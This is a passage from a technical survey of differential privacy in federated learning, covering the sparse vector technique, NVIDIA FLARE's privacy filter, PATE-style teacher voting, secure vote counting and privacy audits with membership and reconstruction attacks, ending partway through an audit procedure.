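| 100% | 105,506 | 106 | 105,506 |
| 10% | 10,550 | 10.6 | 10,550 |
| 1% | 1,055 | 1.1 | 1,055 |
| 0.1% | 105 | 0.1 | 105 |

The factor e^10,550 has more than 4,500 digits, so the guarantee gives no meaningful protection. Advanced composition at δ = 10⁻⁶ lowers the total ε only to about 5,800, and every further epoch adds to it. The 150 parties held 600 images each, or 90,000 in total, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so some images belonged to more than one party. If two parties hold the same image, both of their budgets count toward its total privacy loss.

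Even this large budget requires heavy noise. Shokri and Shmatikov set γ, the largest value a party may upload, to 0.001 and the sensitivity to 2γ, or 0.002. At a budget of 1 per parameter, the release noise has scale 9 × 0.002 = 0.018, which is 18 times γ. The test noise has scale 0.009, so selection is close to random. In a single test, a weight that did not change passes 49.6% of the time, compared with 53.3% for one that changed by the maximum.

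Clipping after the noise is added turns nearly every upload into either +0.001 or −0.001. A network can still learn from such uploads because their signs are right slightly more often than wrong. For a weight whose true change is +0.001, the sign is right 52.7% of the time. After about 330 uploads of the same weight, the accumulated bias is as large as the accumulated noise. With 150 parties that each upload a tenth of their weights, a weight receives about 15 uploads per epoch and reaches that number in about 22 epochs. This fits Shokri and Shmatikov's observation that noisy joint training beat training alone when there were many parties and each shared a large fraction of its weights.

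With a privacy budget of 0.001 per parameter and 0.1% of parameters uploaded, the total of 0.1 per epoch would be a meaningful guarantee. But each uploaded value would have the right sign only 50.003% of the time, and it would take about 300 million uploads of the same weight for the bias toward the right sign to emerge.

The curves therefore show that this kind of training tolerates very noisy updates, but not that it achieves useful accuracy at a meaningful ε. Readers also cannot compare the curves at the same point on the axis, because the total ε for a party that uploads everything is a thousand times that of a party that uploads 0.1%.

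The noise is large partly because of the sensitivity bound. Two clipped values can differ by at most 2γ, even if a party replaces all its records, so noise scaled to this bound is enough for party-level privacy within an epoch. One image among 600 usually has far less influence, but the method adds the same amount of noise anyway. Shokri and Shmatikov expected that bounding the length of the whole gradient would reduce the noise, and noisy gradient descent later bounded the length of each record's gradient.

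### Noise before or after clipping

The pseudocode also has an error that undermines even the stated guarantee. In step 5, the party adds noise to the raw change and clips only the sum. The noise is large enough only for values that differ by at most 2γ, and raw changes can differ by more.

Suppose one record moves a weight's change from −0.05 to +0.05. At a budget of 1 per parameter, the party uploads +0.001 with probability 97% if the change is +0.05 and 3% if it is −0.05, a ratio of about 33. The release's share of the budget, 1/9, allows a ratio of only 1.12. Clipping the change before adding noise fixes this, and clipping again afterwards is safe because the value is already private. Shokri and Shmatikov describe this safe order elsewhere in the paper, so their own program may have been correct, but anyone who copies their pseudocode will clip only after adding noise.

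### Faulty versions and better ways to select

The sparse vector technique has misled many researchers. Lyu and colleagues examined six published or proposed versions and found that four do not give the privacy they promise:

- A version from 2011 lecture notes releases the same noisy value that passed the test. This reveals that the secret threshold lies below that value, so negative answers are no longer free.
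- One from 2014 uses test noise that does not grow with c. Its true ε is (1 + 6c)/4 times the stated one, or about 75 times for c = 50.
- One from 2015 never stops, however many positive answers it has given.
- Another from 2014 never stops either, and adds no noise to the tested values.

A small example shows the last of these. Two counts are 0 and 1 in one dataset and 1 and 0 in its neighbour, and the threshold is 0 before noise. The first dataset gives the answers "below, above" whenever the noisy threshold falls between the two counts. The neighbour could give those answers only if the noisy threshold were both above 1 and at most 0, which is impossible, so an observer who sees them knows which dataset was used.

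Shokri and Shmatikov avoided these mistakes. According to Lyu and colleagues, they used a correct version from a 2014 textbook, which stops after c positive answers and draws separate noise for released values. But this version adds more noise than necessary because it redraws the threshold noise after every positive answer and so has to scale that noise with c. Lyu and colleagues draw the threshold noise once. They also give the tests (2c)^(2/3) times as much budget as the threshold. When they searched for the 50 most frequent items in a dataset of 990,002 records at ε = 0.1, the textbook version selected items that were on average about 30% as frequent as the true top 50, compared with above 95% for their own version.

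For the MNIST network at a budget of 1 per parameter, these modifications would halve the test noise to about 0.0045, which is still 4.5 times the largest possible change.

Lyu and colleagues also found that the technique is unnecessary when all the values are known in advance, as they are for a party that has finished its local epoch, and that the exponential mechanism does better. This mechanism picks one candidate at a time, with probability proportional to exp(ε′v/(2Δ)), where v is the candidate's value and ε′ is the budget for that pick. On a dataset with 2.3 million items and c = 150, the average frequency of the items it selected was 15% below that of the true top items, compared with 59% below for Lyu and colleagues' own version of the sparse vector technique. Raising the threshold and going through the remaining items again can improve that version considerably, but even with the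 best threshold it did no better than the exponential mechanism. The exponential mechanism also fails to make selective sharing work, because with the same selection budget it would pick a weight with the largest possible change only 1.25 times as often as one that had not changed.

Accepting a small δ helps more, because the privacy loss then grows with the square root of the number of positive answers, as Bastian, Dette and Dunsche (2025) note in *Differentially private testing for relevant dependencies in high dimensions*. *High-Dimensional Differentially Private Quantile Regression* (2025) uses this for estimation across several sites. Its algorithm selects the s largest coordinates one by one, drawing fresh Laplace noise each time, and then adds new noise of the same scale to the selected values. For 10,550 weights with sensitivity 0.002, at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that scale is 5.3. Shokri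 and Shmatikov's release noise would have scale 380 at the same ε, and both scales far exceed a largest value of 0.001.

Software can now catch the well-known mistakes in the technique. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) calls the technique's proof "notoriously tricky to write manually" and presents a tool that verifies it. The testing tool in *Testing Differential Privacy with Dual Interpreters* (2020) rejected the four faulty versions and accepted the two correct ones. The corrected version is still used outside joint training. For example, *Continual Release of Densest Subgraphs* (2025) uses it to monitor a changing network.

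### Brain scans and NVIDIA FLARE

In *Privacy-preserving Federated Brain Tumour Segmentation*, Li, Milletari and colleagues (2019) applied the method to medicine, training a network to outline tumours in brain scans. They used 242 training subjects from 13 institutions and treated each institution as a party. The network had about 1.2 million weights, and training took 300 rounds. Without noise, joint training performed about as well as training on pooled data, and sharing only 40% of the weights made almost no difference.

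With the sparse vector technique, accuracy fell as the noise grew, and sharing 10% of the weights worked better than sharing 40%. Li and colleagues compared both settings at the same budget per parameter, so sharing 40% meant four times the total ε as well as four times as many noisy values. They describe the guarantee as strong but give no total ε for the 300 rounds. By their formula, keeping the release noise no larger than the clipping bound would require an ε of 240,000 per round when a party shares 10% of the weights.

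They also appear to have reversed Lyu and colleagues' advice on splitting the budget. They give the threshold about 13 times as much as the tests, whereas following the advice would give the tests about 3,900 times as much as the threshold. This reduces accuracy but not privacy. However, their pseudocode repeats the unsafe order of noise and clipping.

Most of the paper's authors worked at NVIDIA, and the company's open-source framework for joint training, FLARE, includes a filter of the same kind. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.filters.svt_privacy* (2021), epsilon defaults to 0.1, but this budget covers only the threshold noise. The filter uses it to derive a separate, much larger budget for the tests. For a network with 1.2 million weights and a tenth uploaded, the test budget is 386 per round. The released values use 0.1 each, or 12,000 in all. This code, too, adds the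 release noise to unclipped changes.

NVIDIA has since become more cautious. Its *Differential Privacy in FLARE* for version 2.7.2 promised "formal epsilon-differential privacy guarantees" for the filter, but the edition for version 2.8.1 omits that phrase. The filter now adds up its three budgets within each round and over all rounds, and NVIDIA recommends noisy gradient descent for stronger protection of individual records.

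The default noise on the released values has not changed. According to NVIDIA's *nvflare.app_common.filters.svt_privacy module*, epsilon now covers the whole selection phase, but the release budget is still 0.1 times the number of uploaded weights unless the user sets it. For the brain tumour network, the total budget would reach 3.6 million over 300 rounds. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* mentions fixes to the filter without describing them, so users should check that their version clips before it adds noise. FLARE also offers a filter that shares only the largest changes and adds no noise, so it cannot provide differential privacy.

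Research on brain tumours has moved towards other methods. Li and colleagues planned to try noisy gradient descent next. *Differential Privacy for Adaptive Weight Aggregation in Federated Tumor Segmentation* (2023) combines differential privacy with an average that weights parties by the similarity of their models, and *Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation* (2026) continues this approach. *Federated brain tumor segmentation* (2024), an extensive benchmark, leaves differential privacy to future work because of the computation it requires.

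### Where selection still helps

Selective sharing can reduce the amount of data parties send. For 90 parties that each upload a tenth of a network with 140,106 weights, Shokri and Shmatikov calculate 38.5 megabytes of uploads per epoch. Their formula counts bits, so the uploads are actually about 5 megabytes, compared with 50 for uploading everything. But if every party still downloads the whole network, that adds another 50 megabytes, and total traffic falls by less than half. Secure aggregation reduces the saving further because it adds the parties' messages position by position, so parties that select different weights have to fill the gaps with masked zeros.

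Selection also helps when each record affects only a few weights. A text model usually starts with an embedding table, which has one row of weights for each word, and a record changes only the rows for the words it contains. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, warns that adding noise only to those rows voids the privacy guarantee. If only one patient's record contains the name of a rare disease, a change in the row for that name reveals that the record was used.

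Adding noise to every row protects privacy but turns a small update into a much larger one. *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models* (Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents two training algorithms that keep updates sparse, reducing gradient size by a factor of up to a million at comparable accuracy. *Wide Network Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) adds a private selection step to noisy gradient descent, and the sparse vector technique is one way to perform that step.

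Theoretical results suggest that exploiting sparsity can greatly reduce error. *Differentially Private Optimization with Sparse Gradients* (2024) gives error rates for averaging vectors of length 1 with d entries, at most s of them nonzero. For n records under pure differential privacy, the error is at most the smaller of √(s ln d/(εn)) and √(sd)/(εn), ignoring constant factors. With 50,000 records, a million weights, 20 nonzero entries per record and ε = 0.5, this bound is about 0.1. Chaudhuri and colleagues' vector noise, which ignores sparsity, would have an average length of 80.

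The sparse vector technique works best on totals over all parties. In *Complexity of Differentially Private Selection via Federated APIs*, Asi, Feldman and colleagues (October 2026) studied how to pick the best of d candidates when each person gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1. They proved that any method that sees only noisy sums needs on the order of √d/ε people, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. They therefore propose that systems for joint computation offer the sparse vector technique as a basic operation that reports only whether a total over all parties exceeds a threshold. This reduces the error to about log(dn)/ε. Ignoring constants, with a million candidates and ε = 0.5, a method that uses noisy sums needs about 2,000 people to find even a clear winner. With the new operation, 50,000 patients could choose a candidate whose total score is within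 about 50 points of the best.

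## Combining the parties' predictions by voting

The parties can also combine their classifiers' predictions without sharing the classifiers themselves. Each party's classifier votes on a label for every example in a set of auxiliary data, which are unlabelled and need no protection. A new classifier then learns from these examples and the labels chosen by vote. The local classifiers can be of any type.

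The hospitals could instead answer the public's questions directly by voting. But every answer reveals a little about their records, so answering indefinitely would use up any privacy budget. If they train a new classifier, the privacy loss stops growing once training ends, and anyone can use the classifier without limit.

### Majority labels and weighted labels

In *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data*, Hamm, Cao and Belkin (2016) developed this idea for new classifiers trained by regularised empirical risk minimisation. A trusted entity collects the M local classifiers, uses them to label N auxiliary examples, trains the new classifier on these examples and adds noise to its weights. The privacy guarantee is party-level, so the proof must allow for one party's classifier changing completely.

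The first version of the method labels each auxiliary record by majority vote. Suppose that on every record 49 hospitals vote +1 and 50 vote −1, and that a tie counts as +1. The hundredth hospital then decides every label. If its classifier switches from always voting +1 to always voting −1, all the labels flip, and the classifier trained on them reverses its predictions. The gradient of the average loss can change by up to 2, so the weights can move by up to 2/λ. Adding parties or auxiliary records does not lower this bound. Such a run of near-ties is very unlikely, but the noise must be large enough to mask the change it would cause.

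The second version uses the share of +1 votes, α(x), and gives each example the loss

α(x) · ℓ(wᵀx) + (1 − α(x)) · ℓ(−wᵀx)

where ℓ(z) is log(1 + e^(−z)) for logistic regression. A record with 80 of 100 votes counts as 0.8 of a positive example and 0.2 of a negative one. One changed vote moves α by only 1/M, so the sensitivity falls to

2/(Mλ)

In the running example, the noise scale is 400 for majority labels and 4 for weighted ones. The scale of 4 is still 500 times the 0.008 needed for record-level privacy when the parties average their weights and add noise once, because it protects all 500 of a hospital's records together. With 20 weights, a scale of 4 gives a noise vector with an average length of 80, while the weight vector is at most 11.8 long, so the classifier is useless.

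Party-level privacy explains only part of this, because averaging weights with the same party-level guarantee needs a noise scale of just 0.47. The proof by Hamm and colleagues also calls for twice the noise that logistic regression needs, because it uses a bound of 2 for the sum of two slopes, which for logistic regression is always exactly 1. Halving the noise gives a scale of 2, which is still about four times what averaging needs.

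### How the error falls with the number of parties

Hamm and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δₚ − δₛ, the expected loss of the private classifier exceeds that of any reference weights w₀ by at most

4d²(c + λ) log²(d/δₚ) / (λ²M²ε²) + 16(32 + log(1/δₛ)) / (λN) + (λ/2)‖w₀‖²

Here d is the number of weights, and c is 1/4 for logistic regression. The first term comes from the noise and shrinks with the square of the number of parties, M. The corresponding term for majority labels does not depend on M. The second term comes from the limited number of auxiliary examples.

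In the running example, with δₚ = δₛ = 0.05, the first term is about 60,000, whereas a classifier with all weights at zero has a loss of only 0.69. The first term falls to 0.1 at about 77,000 parties, and the second reaches 0.1 at about 560,000 auxiliary examples. The constants are pessimistic, but the method suits large numbers of phones better than a hundred hospitals. The bound also measures loss against the parties' votes, so it does not limit how often those votes are wrong.

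### Three experiments with thousands of parties

Hamm and colleagues tested logistic regression with λ = 0.0001. They used about a tenth of each training set as auxiliary data and divided the rest at random.

| Task | Parties | Records per party, at the largest number of parties | Auxiliary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising six activities from phone sensors | 1,000 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Detecting network intrusions | 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 | 22 | 43,000 |
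| Detecting malicious web addresses | 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 | 9 | 16,000 |

In activity recognition, a classifier trained on the pooled data was about 90% accurate, and a single party's classifier was 47% accurate. Without noise, majority labels gave 79% accuracy, weighted labels 76% and averaged weights 67%. With noise, majority labels were already useless at ε = 10, while weighted labels and averaged weights remained more accurate than a single party's classifier down to about ε = 1.

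The other two tasks gave similar curves, with a wider gap to pooled training for web addresses. In intrusion detection with 20,000 parties, weighted labels nearly matched pooled training down to about ε = 0.1, which is better than expected from the noise formula. At that setting the noise scale is 10, which shifts the score of a record of length 1 by about 111 in either direction, while no score can exceed 118 without noise. Drawing separate Laplace noise for each weight would explain the good result but would give less privacy than stated.

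### Adding noise to the votes

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) adds the noise to the votes instead of the weights. In its method, called private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE), the local classifiers are the teachers and the new classifier is the student. For each auxiliary example, an aggregator counts the votes for every class, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/γ to each count and reveals only the class with the highest noisy count. The student can be any kind of model, including a neural network.

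If a teacher changes its vote, one class loses a vote and another gains one, so each answer is 2γ-differentially private. With γ = 0.05, the noise has scale 20 and each answer has ε = 0.1. (The paper twice states 0.05, but its theorem gives 0.1.) The proof assumes that one changed record can alter a teacher arbitrarily, so the guarantee covers all of the teacher's training data.

Each label weakens the privacy guarantee, so the student should need few of them. In the MNIST experiment, 250 teachers had about 240 images each and were on average 84% accurate. The student had 9,000 unlabelled images and obtained labels for 100 of them. It learned what digits look like from all the images and used the labels to tell the classes apart. It reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for a network trained on all the private images.

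### Why agreement saves privacy

Suppose 100 hospitals vote 80 to 20 on whether a patient will return, and the noise has scale 20. The minority answer wins if the noise overcomes the gap of 60 votes, which happens with probability

(2 + 60γ) / (4e^(60γ)) = 5/(4e³) = 6.2%

If one hospital switches sides, the vote becomes 79 to 21 and the probability of the minority answer rises to 6.7%. The majority answer becomes less likely by a factor of only 1.006, while ε = 0.1 allows a factor of up to 1.105. An observer who sees the majority answer therefore learns almost nothing about that hospital.

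When the vote splits 52 to 48, the minority answer wins 45% of the time, so the result is little better than a coin toss. Switching one vote changes the probability of the majority answer by a factor of 1.047. A close vote therefore reveals more about each party's vote than a lopsided one does.

Papernot and colleagues use this in their accounting. Let q bound the probability that the leading class loses, and let Z be the privacy loss of the answer. If q is small enough, then for any l above zero

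E[e^(lZ)] ≤ (1 − q) · ((1 − q)/(1 − e^(2γ)q))^l + q · e^(2γl)

As q approaches zero, the right side approaches 1, which means no privacy loss. For each question, the program takes the smaller of this bound and the ordinary worst-case bound, then adds up the logarithms. The table shows the totals for 100 questions with the same split, at noise scale 20 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Votes on every question | Minority answer wins | Total ε |
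|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 45% | 5.8 |
| 80 to 20 | 6.2% | 2.8 |
| 200 to 50 | 0.13% | 0.52 |

The last two rows have the same percentage split, but 250 voters leave a much larger gap for the noise to overcome.

The total ε now depends on the private data, so the hospitals cannot know it before they vote, and publishing it reveals something about how strongly the teachers agreed. The 2016 results do not account for this leakage. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) shows how to publish a noisy version of ε, which adds less than 50% to the raw figure. A reviewer should ask whether a stated ε includes this addition.

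### Refusing to answer contested questions

The 2018 paper also lets the aggregator decline questions on which the teachers disagree:

1. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the highest vote count and compares the result with a threshold, usually 60% to 80% of the number of teachers.
2. If the noisy count reaches the threshold, it adds fresh Gaussian noise with a smaller standard deviation σ₂ to all the counts and reveals the winner.
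3. Otherwise it gives no label, and the student drops the example.

With 100 hospitals, a threshold of 70 and σ₁ = 20, an 80–20 vote passes the check 69% of the time and a 52–48 vote passes 18% of the time. Each check adds to the total ε, even when the aggregator then gives no answer. At this noise level, 100 checks alone bring the total ε above 2 at δ = 10⁻⁶. For MNIST, Papernot and colleagues therefore used a larger σ₁ of 150, with 250 teachers and a threshold of 200. An 80–20 split then passes half the time and a 52–48 split about a third of the time, so the check does a poor job of separating strong majorities from narrow ones unless there are thousands of voters.

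Gaussian noise and refusal together still improved every result. The first three tasks used 250 teachers. The fourth, recognising 150 printed symbols, used 5,000 teachers trained on 65 million images, some mislabelled.

| Data | Laplace noise, all questions answered | Gaussian noise, contested questions refused | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0% at ε = 2.04 | 98.5% at ε = 1.97 | 99.2% |
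| SVHN | 90.7% at ε = 8.19 | 91.6% at ε = 4.96 | 92.8% |
| Adult | 83.0% at ε = 2.66 | 83.7% at ε = 1.90 | 85.0% |
| Printed symbols | 72.4% at ε = 4.3 | 75.5% at ε = 2.03 | 82.2% |

Another variant also takes the student's own predictions into account and uses the privacy budget mainly for labels where the teachers disagree with the student. On the printed symbols, this lowered ε to 0.84, with an accuracy of 73.2%.

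Refusal has a drawback in medicine. Patients for whom the hospitals' predictions disagree are often unusual or borderline, so the student model gets few labels for them and has to learn the boundary between classes mostly from easy cases.

### When the teachers are real organisations

In these experiments, one organisation's data were split at random into as many parts as the method needed, but hospitals cannot choose how many of them there are. The next table shows how many labels a group can release at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, with Gaussian noise and worst-case accounting, if the noisy result of an 80–20 vote must match the majority 95% of the time.

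| Parties | Labels |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 |
| 250 | 32 |
| 1,000 | about 510 |
| 5,000 | about 12,800 |

The number of labels grows with the square of the number of parties. If the 100 hospitals wanted 100 labels, each count would need noise with a standard deviation of about 115 votes, and even a unanimous vote would give the wrong label 27% of the time. Accounting that depends on the votes can allow considerably more labels for the same privacy budget, as the example with 250 voters showed, but only when the gap between the classes' vote counts is large relative to the noise.

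This noise has little benefit for hospitals that need only record-level privacy. One record among 500 rarely changes a hospital's predictions, but the proof treats every vote as if it could change. Papernot and colleagues expect that assumptions about how the teachers learn could give stronger guarantees.

Voting can also fail when the parties' data differ. If only ten of the 100 hospitals have ever treated a certain disease, at most ten classifiers can recognise it, and the other 90 will outvote them. The hospitals may even agree strongly on the wrong answer, and the label then passes the filter with a small calculated privacy loss. In the test closest to the running example, Papernot and colleagues used 250 random slices of one dataset to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The student was 93.94% accurate at ε = 1.44, compared with 93.81% without privacy,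 a difference of about eight patients in the test set. Random slices of one dataset resemble each other, so this result is only weak evidence of how well voting would work across 250 hospitals with different patients.

The teachers must also train on different people's records, because a patient treated at three hospitals can change three votes. *Individualized PATE* (2022) extends the method to give individual guarantees to people who want different levels of protection.

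### Counting votes without a trusted counter

The method of Hamm and colleagues and the original teacher ensembles both require someone to see the individual classifiers or votes. *Towards Distributed Privacy-Preserving Prediction* (Lyu, Law and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by having each party add a share of the noise to its vote and encrypt the result. The aggregator adds up the encrypted votes without reading them. It can decrypt the total only with the help of at least two-thirds of the parties, so the protocol still works if fewer than a third drop out or collude.

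The hospitals can generate the noise by tossing coins. For a yes-or-no question, they need to count only the yes votes. A single answer uses the whole privacy budget of ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ and requires at least 726 tosses in total. With 100 hospitals, each tosses eight coins, subtracts four from the number of heads, and adds the result to its vote of 0 or 1. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of 14 votes, so an 80–20 vote comes out wrong about 2% of the time. If up to a third of the hospitals may collude, each must toss 11 coins.

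Lyu and colleagues found that noisy voting was nearly as accurate as noiseless voting from about ε = 0.05 per answer, both on MNIST with 250 parties and on intrusion detection with 100. Breast cancer diagnosis needed a larger ε, probably because there were only 20 parties with about 19 records each. The encryption took milliseconds, and each party exchanged less than eight kilobytes per question when there were ten classes.

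The paper's privacy claims need some corrections. With several classes, one changed vote moves two counts, but the paper sets the noise as if it moved one. Its Gaussian noise should be √2 times larger. The paper also wrongly treats the sum of discrete Gaussian shares as another discrete Gaussian, though its coin-toss noise adds up correctly. Most of its results use δ = 0.001 per answer, so a hundred answers would have a total δ of 0.1 under basic composition. The paper leaves the privacy accounting over many answers to future work.

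The aggregator in this scheme also sees the noisy counts for all classes. Agreement among the parties reduces the privacy loss only when nobody sees more than the winning class, because noisy counts reveal as much after a clear vote as after a close one. To keep this reduction, the parties would have to find the winning class under encryption too.

For weighted labels and logistic regression, a single secure sum can replace the trusted entity. The votes affect training only through the average of α(x) · x over the auxiliary examples, which is a list of d numbers. Each hospital can add up the auxiliary records for which it votes +1 and divide by N. The group then averages these lists securely and adds noise once. One hospital can move the average by at most 1/M, or 0.01 in the running example. Anyone can then train on the noisy average and the public examples, and try any number of values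 of λ with no further loss of privacy. The noise is still too large in the running example, where its average length is 0.4 and the hospitals' average is never longer than 1, but the method would work well with several thousand parties.

Confidential and private collaborative learning, which Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues published in 2021, also hides the records being labeled from the parties that label them. A hospital that wants a label for a patient's record encrypts the record, and the other hospitals run their classifiers on the encrypted version. A separate participant, the privacy guardian, adds noise to the hidden votes, and only the hospital that asked learns the winning class. Each hospital uses the labels it receives to improve its own classifier, so the group doesn't need a shared student model. The guardian must not collude with the hospital that asks, and running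 neural networks on encrypted records is slow.

### Is there better noise than Gaussian?

Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, tested whether other kinds of noise would give more accurate labels. They drew noise from a family of distributions with density proportional to exp(−|x|^β/σ), where β = 1 gives Laplace noise and β = 2 gives Gaussian noise. They added this noise to the original votes of the 250 MNIST and SVHN teachers, comparing 20 values of β between 1 and 4 at equal privacy. Accuracy was about the same for values from 1 to 2.5 and slightly lower for larger ones.

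A group with too few voters can therefore gain more by requesting fewer labels, or by choosing better examples to label, than by changing the noise, which is unlikely to solve the problem. In the 2016 experiments, student models were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate when the examples they were least certain about were labeled first than when the same number of labels went to arbitrary examples.

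### Where the auxiliary data come from

All these methods need unlabelled examples that resemble the private ones, but the most sensitive records often have no public equivalent. Bao and Bindschaedler describe the same dilemma for pretraining on public data. Results improve as the public data become more similar to the private data, but it also becomes more doubtful that the public data need no protection.

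Hamm and colleagues respond that unlabelled data are much easier to collect than labelled data, and Papernot and colleagues respond that public collections exist even in medicine. Both are right for common kinds of data, such as chest X-rays. But their experiments do not test these claims, because they took the auxiliary examples from the same datasets as the private ones. The teacher–student method in Bao and Bindschaedler's comparison of published results also took its auxiliary data from the same dataset as its private data, CIFAR-10, on which it reached 70.8% accuracy at ε = 2.92.

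*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) gives better evidence that the data being labelled can differ somewhat from the private data. A private classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labelled 210,000 images from ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs. A student trained on those labels was 91.86% accurate on CIFAR-10. However, both collections show everyday objects, and a hospital with records of a rare disease may not find other data so similar to its own.

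The method also gives a different kind of guarantee, called PAC privacy, which assumes that the private training set is a random draw from a known distribution. The method measures how much the predictions vary between draws and adds just enough noise to limit what an observer learns on average. Zhu and colleagues prove that an attacker who guesses whether a record was used is right at most 50.49% of the time, and compare this to differential privacy with ε = 0.02 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The two guarantees match only in that success rate, so 0.02 is not the system's ε.

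The hospitals can also use some of their own records as auxiliary data and protect those as well. Hamm and colleagues show that, with weighted labels, protecting any one auxiliary record takes (N + M − 1)/N times as much noise, where N is the number of auxiliary records and M is the number of parties. For 10,000 auxiliary records and 100 parties, that is 1% more noise. The noise limits only what the finished classifier reveals about the record. The other hospitals still have to see the record to vote on it, unless they vote under encryption.

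The parties can also generate the examples. A generator produces artificial records, the teachers vote on whether each one looks real, and the generator learns from their noisy votes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a comparison in which generators trained this way often balanced privacy and usefulness better than generators trained with noisy gradients, provided the sensitive data could be divided effectively among the teachers.

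## Testing whether the privacy claim holds

A privacy proof covers an algorithm, and the program the hospitals run may not match it. The program may shuffle records where the proof assumes random sampling, draw its noise from too coarse a grid of numbers, or use a formula with a factor missing. Checking the classifier's accuracy will not reveal such faults, because too little noise makes the classifier look better. Researchers therefore test privacy by attacking the system. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), such tests serve both to check that a guarantee holds in practice and to estimate how much a system leaks.

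### What a curious server can learn

In Shokri and Shmatikov's selective-sharing system, each party sends some of its weight changes to a server. Phong, Aono and colleagues pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017) that an honest-but-curious server may learn the parties' data from these uploads. Phong and Phuong wrote in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Weight Transmission* (2018) that the risk remains even if a party sends only 1% to 10% of its gradients.

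The basic system added no noise. A second version did, but Phong and Phuong cite a calculation that its ε could reach 600,000. They also argue that data can leak even with noise, because secrecy and differential privacy are separate goals. This overstates the risk to individual patients. If a hospital adds enough noise to its messages before sending them to satisfy record-level differential privacy at ε = 0.5, the server can learn little about any one patient, even without encryption, though it can still learn what the hospital's patients have in common.

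Phong and colleagues responded by encrypting the gradients so that the server can add them up without reading them. But if the server colludes with a party, the two can work out another party's gradient by comparing the weights before and after an update. Phong and Phuong instead pass encrypted weights from party to party. They prove that colluders can recover an honest party's records only by solving nonlinear equations with more unknowns than equations. This guarantee is weaker than differential privacy, because an attacker who suspects that a certain patient's record was used can check whether the weights fit that guess without solving for every record.

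### What another party can learn

Parties also see the shared model as it changes. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) showed in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that a party can infer that an exact record, such as a specific location, is in another party's data. A party could also tell when a person first appeared in the photos used to train a gender classifier. Record-level privacy limits the first inference, but it limits the second only weakly if the person appears in many photos.

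*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes an attack in which an ordinary party imitates another party's data. The attacker could see the shared weights during training, but could not see the victim's records or control the server. It trained a generator, a network that produces artificial images, until the shared model assigned those images to the victim's class. It could also make the victim's updates more revealing by adding mislabelled images to the joint training. In one test, 40 honest parties each held photographs of one person's face, and a 41st party with no data of its own reconstructed one of those faces.

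Some of these experiments used Shokri and Shmatikov's noise, and the generator still worked with privacy budgets of 10 and 100 per uploaded weight. At 0.01 per weight the generator failed, but so did the joint training. Hitaj and colleagues concluded that record-level privacy is ineffective against their attack.

The experiments cannot support such a broad conclusion. When a party uploaded every weight of the network for handwritten digits, even a budget of 0.01 per weight added up to an ε of about 1,060 per pass over the data, so none of these settings gave a meaningful guarantee for a single record. Hitaj and colleagues concede that the ε was very large. They expect the attack to succeed at a single-digit ε too, as long as the model learns, but they did not test this.

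### Is learning about a class a breach?

Hitaj and colleagues object that the differential privacy guarantee protects the wrong thing, since someone whose face a stranger can reconstruct gains little from keeping each single photo secret. They do not say that they broke differential privacy. The artificial face is not one of the training photographs, and the attacker cannot tell whether any particular photograph was used. They would protect everything a user or device holds, but did not know how to build a practical system that does so.

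In the lecture slides *Privacy in the Year 2027*, Shmatikov defends the opposite view, defining a breach as the difference between what a model reveals about a member of its training set and what it reveals about anyone else in the population. By this standard, a generator that produces typical members of a class has only extracted what the model was meant to learn. Shmatikov co-designed the system that Hitaj and colleagues attacked, but the definition matches that of differential privacy.

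The two sides are thinking of different classes. In the running example, the class of returning patients includes people from all 100 hospitals, and a generator would produce a typical returning patient. In the face experiment, each class was one person, and one party held all ten photographs of that person. Without those photographs the model could not have learned the face. So there was a breach even by Shmatikov's standard, if one applies it to people rather than photographs. A record-level guarantee of ε = 0.5 would have meant ε = 5 for the ten photographs together.

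Hospitals should check before training whether any class comes from a single person or hospital. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, the artificial examples an attacker generates for that class describe that hospital's patients, and record-level privacy does not prevent this. Secure aggregation does not help either, because the attacker needs only the shared model.

### Attacks on the finished classifier

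An outsider sees less than a party does. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) distinguishes black-box attackers, who can only run the model on inputs they choose, from white-box attackers, who can inspect its internals.

Shmatikov describes a black-box membership inference attack on classifiers trained without privacy noise. The attacker trains imitation models on similar data and uses them to learn how a model's confidence differs between its training records and other records. The attack can work even on a model that does well on new records.

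Record-level privacy limits the detection rate of every such attack. When ε = 0.5 and the false alarm rate is 5%, the limit is 8.2%. A single attack that exceeds the limit therefore disproves the privacy claim.

### From a detection rate to a lower bound

A privacy audit turns this reasoning into a measurement. It rearranges the limit on the detection rate to give

ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate)

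The audit then proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor makes up a test record, called a canary, that should be easy to detect, such as a fictional patient with an unusual combination of measurements.
2. The auditor trains many classifiers with the canary and many with an ordinary record in its place, using fresh random numbers each time. (For a guarantee under add-or-remove, the auditor leaves the canary out instead of replacing it.)
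3. Each classifier gets a score for how well it fits the canary. The auditor uses some of the runs to choose a threshold for the score and sets those runs aside.
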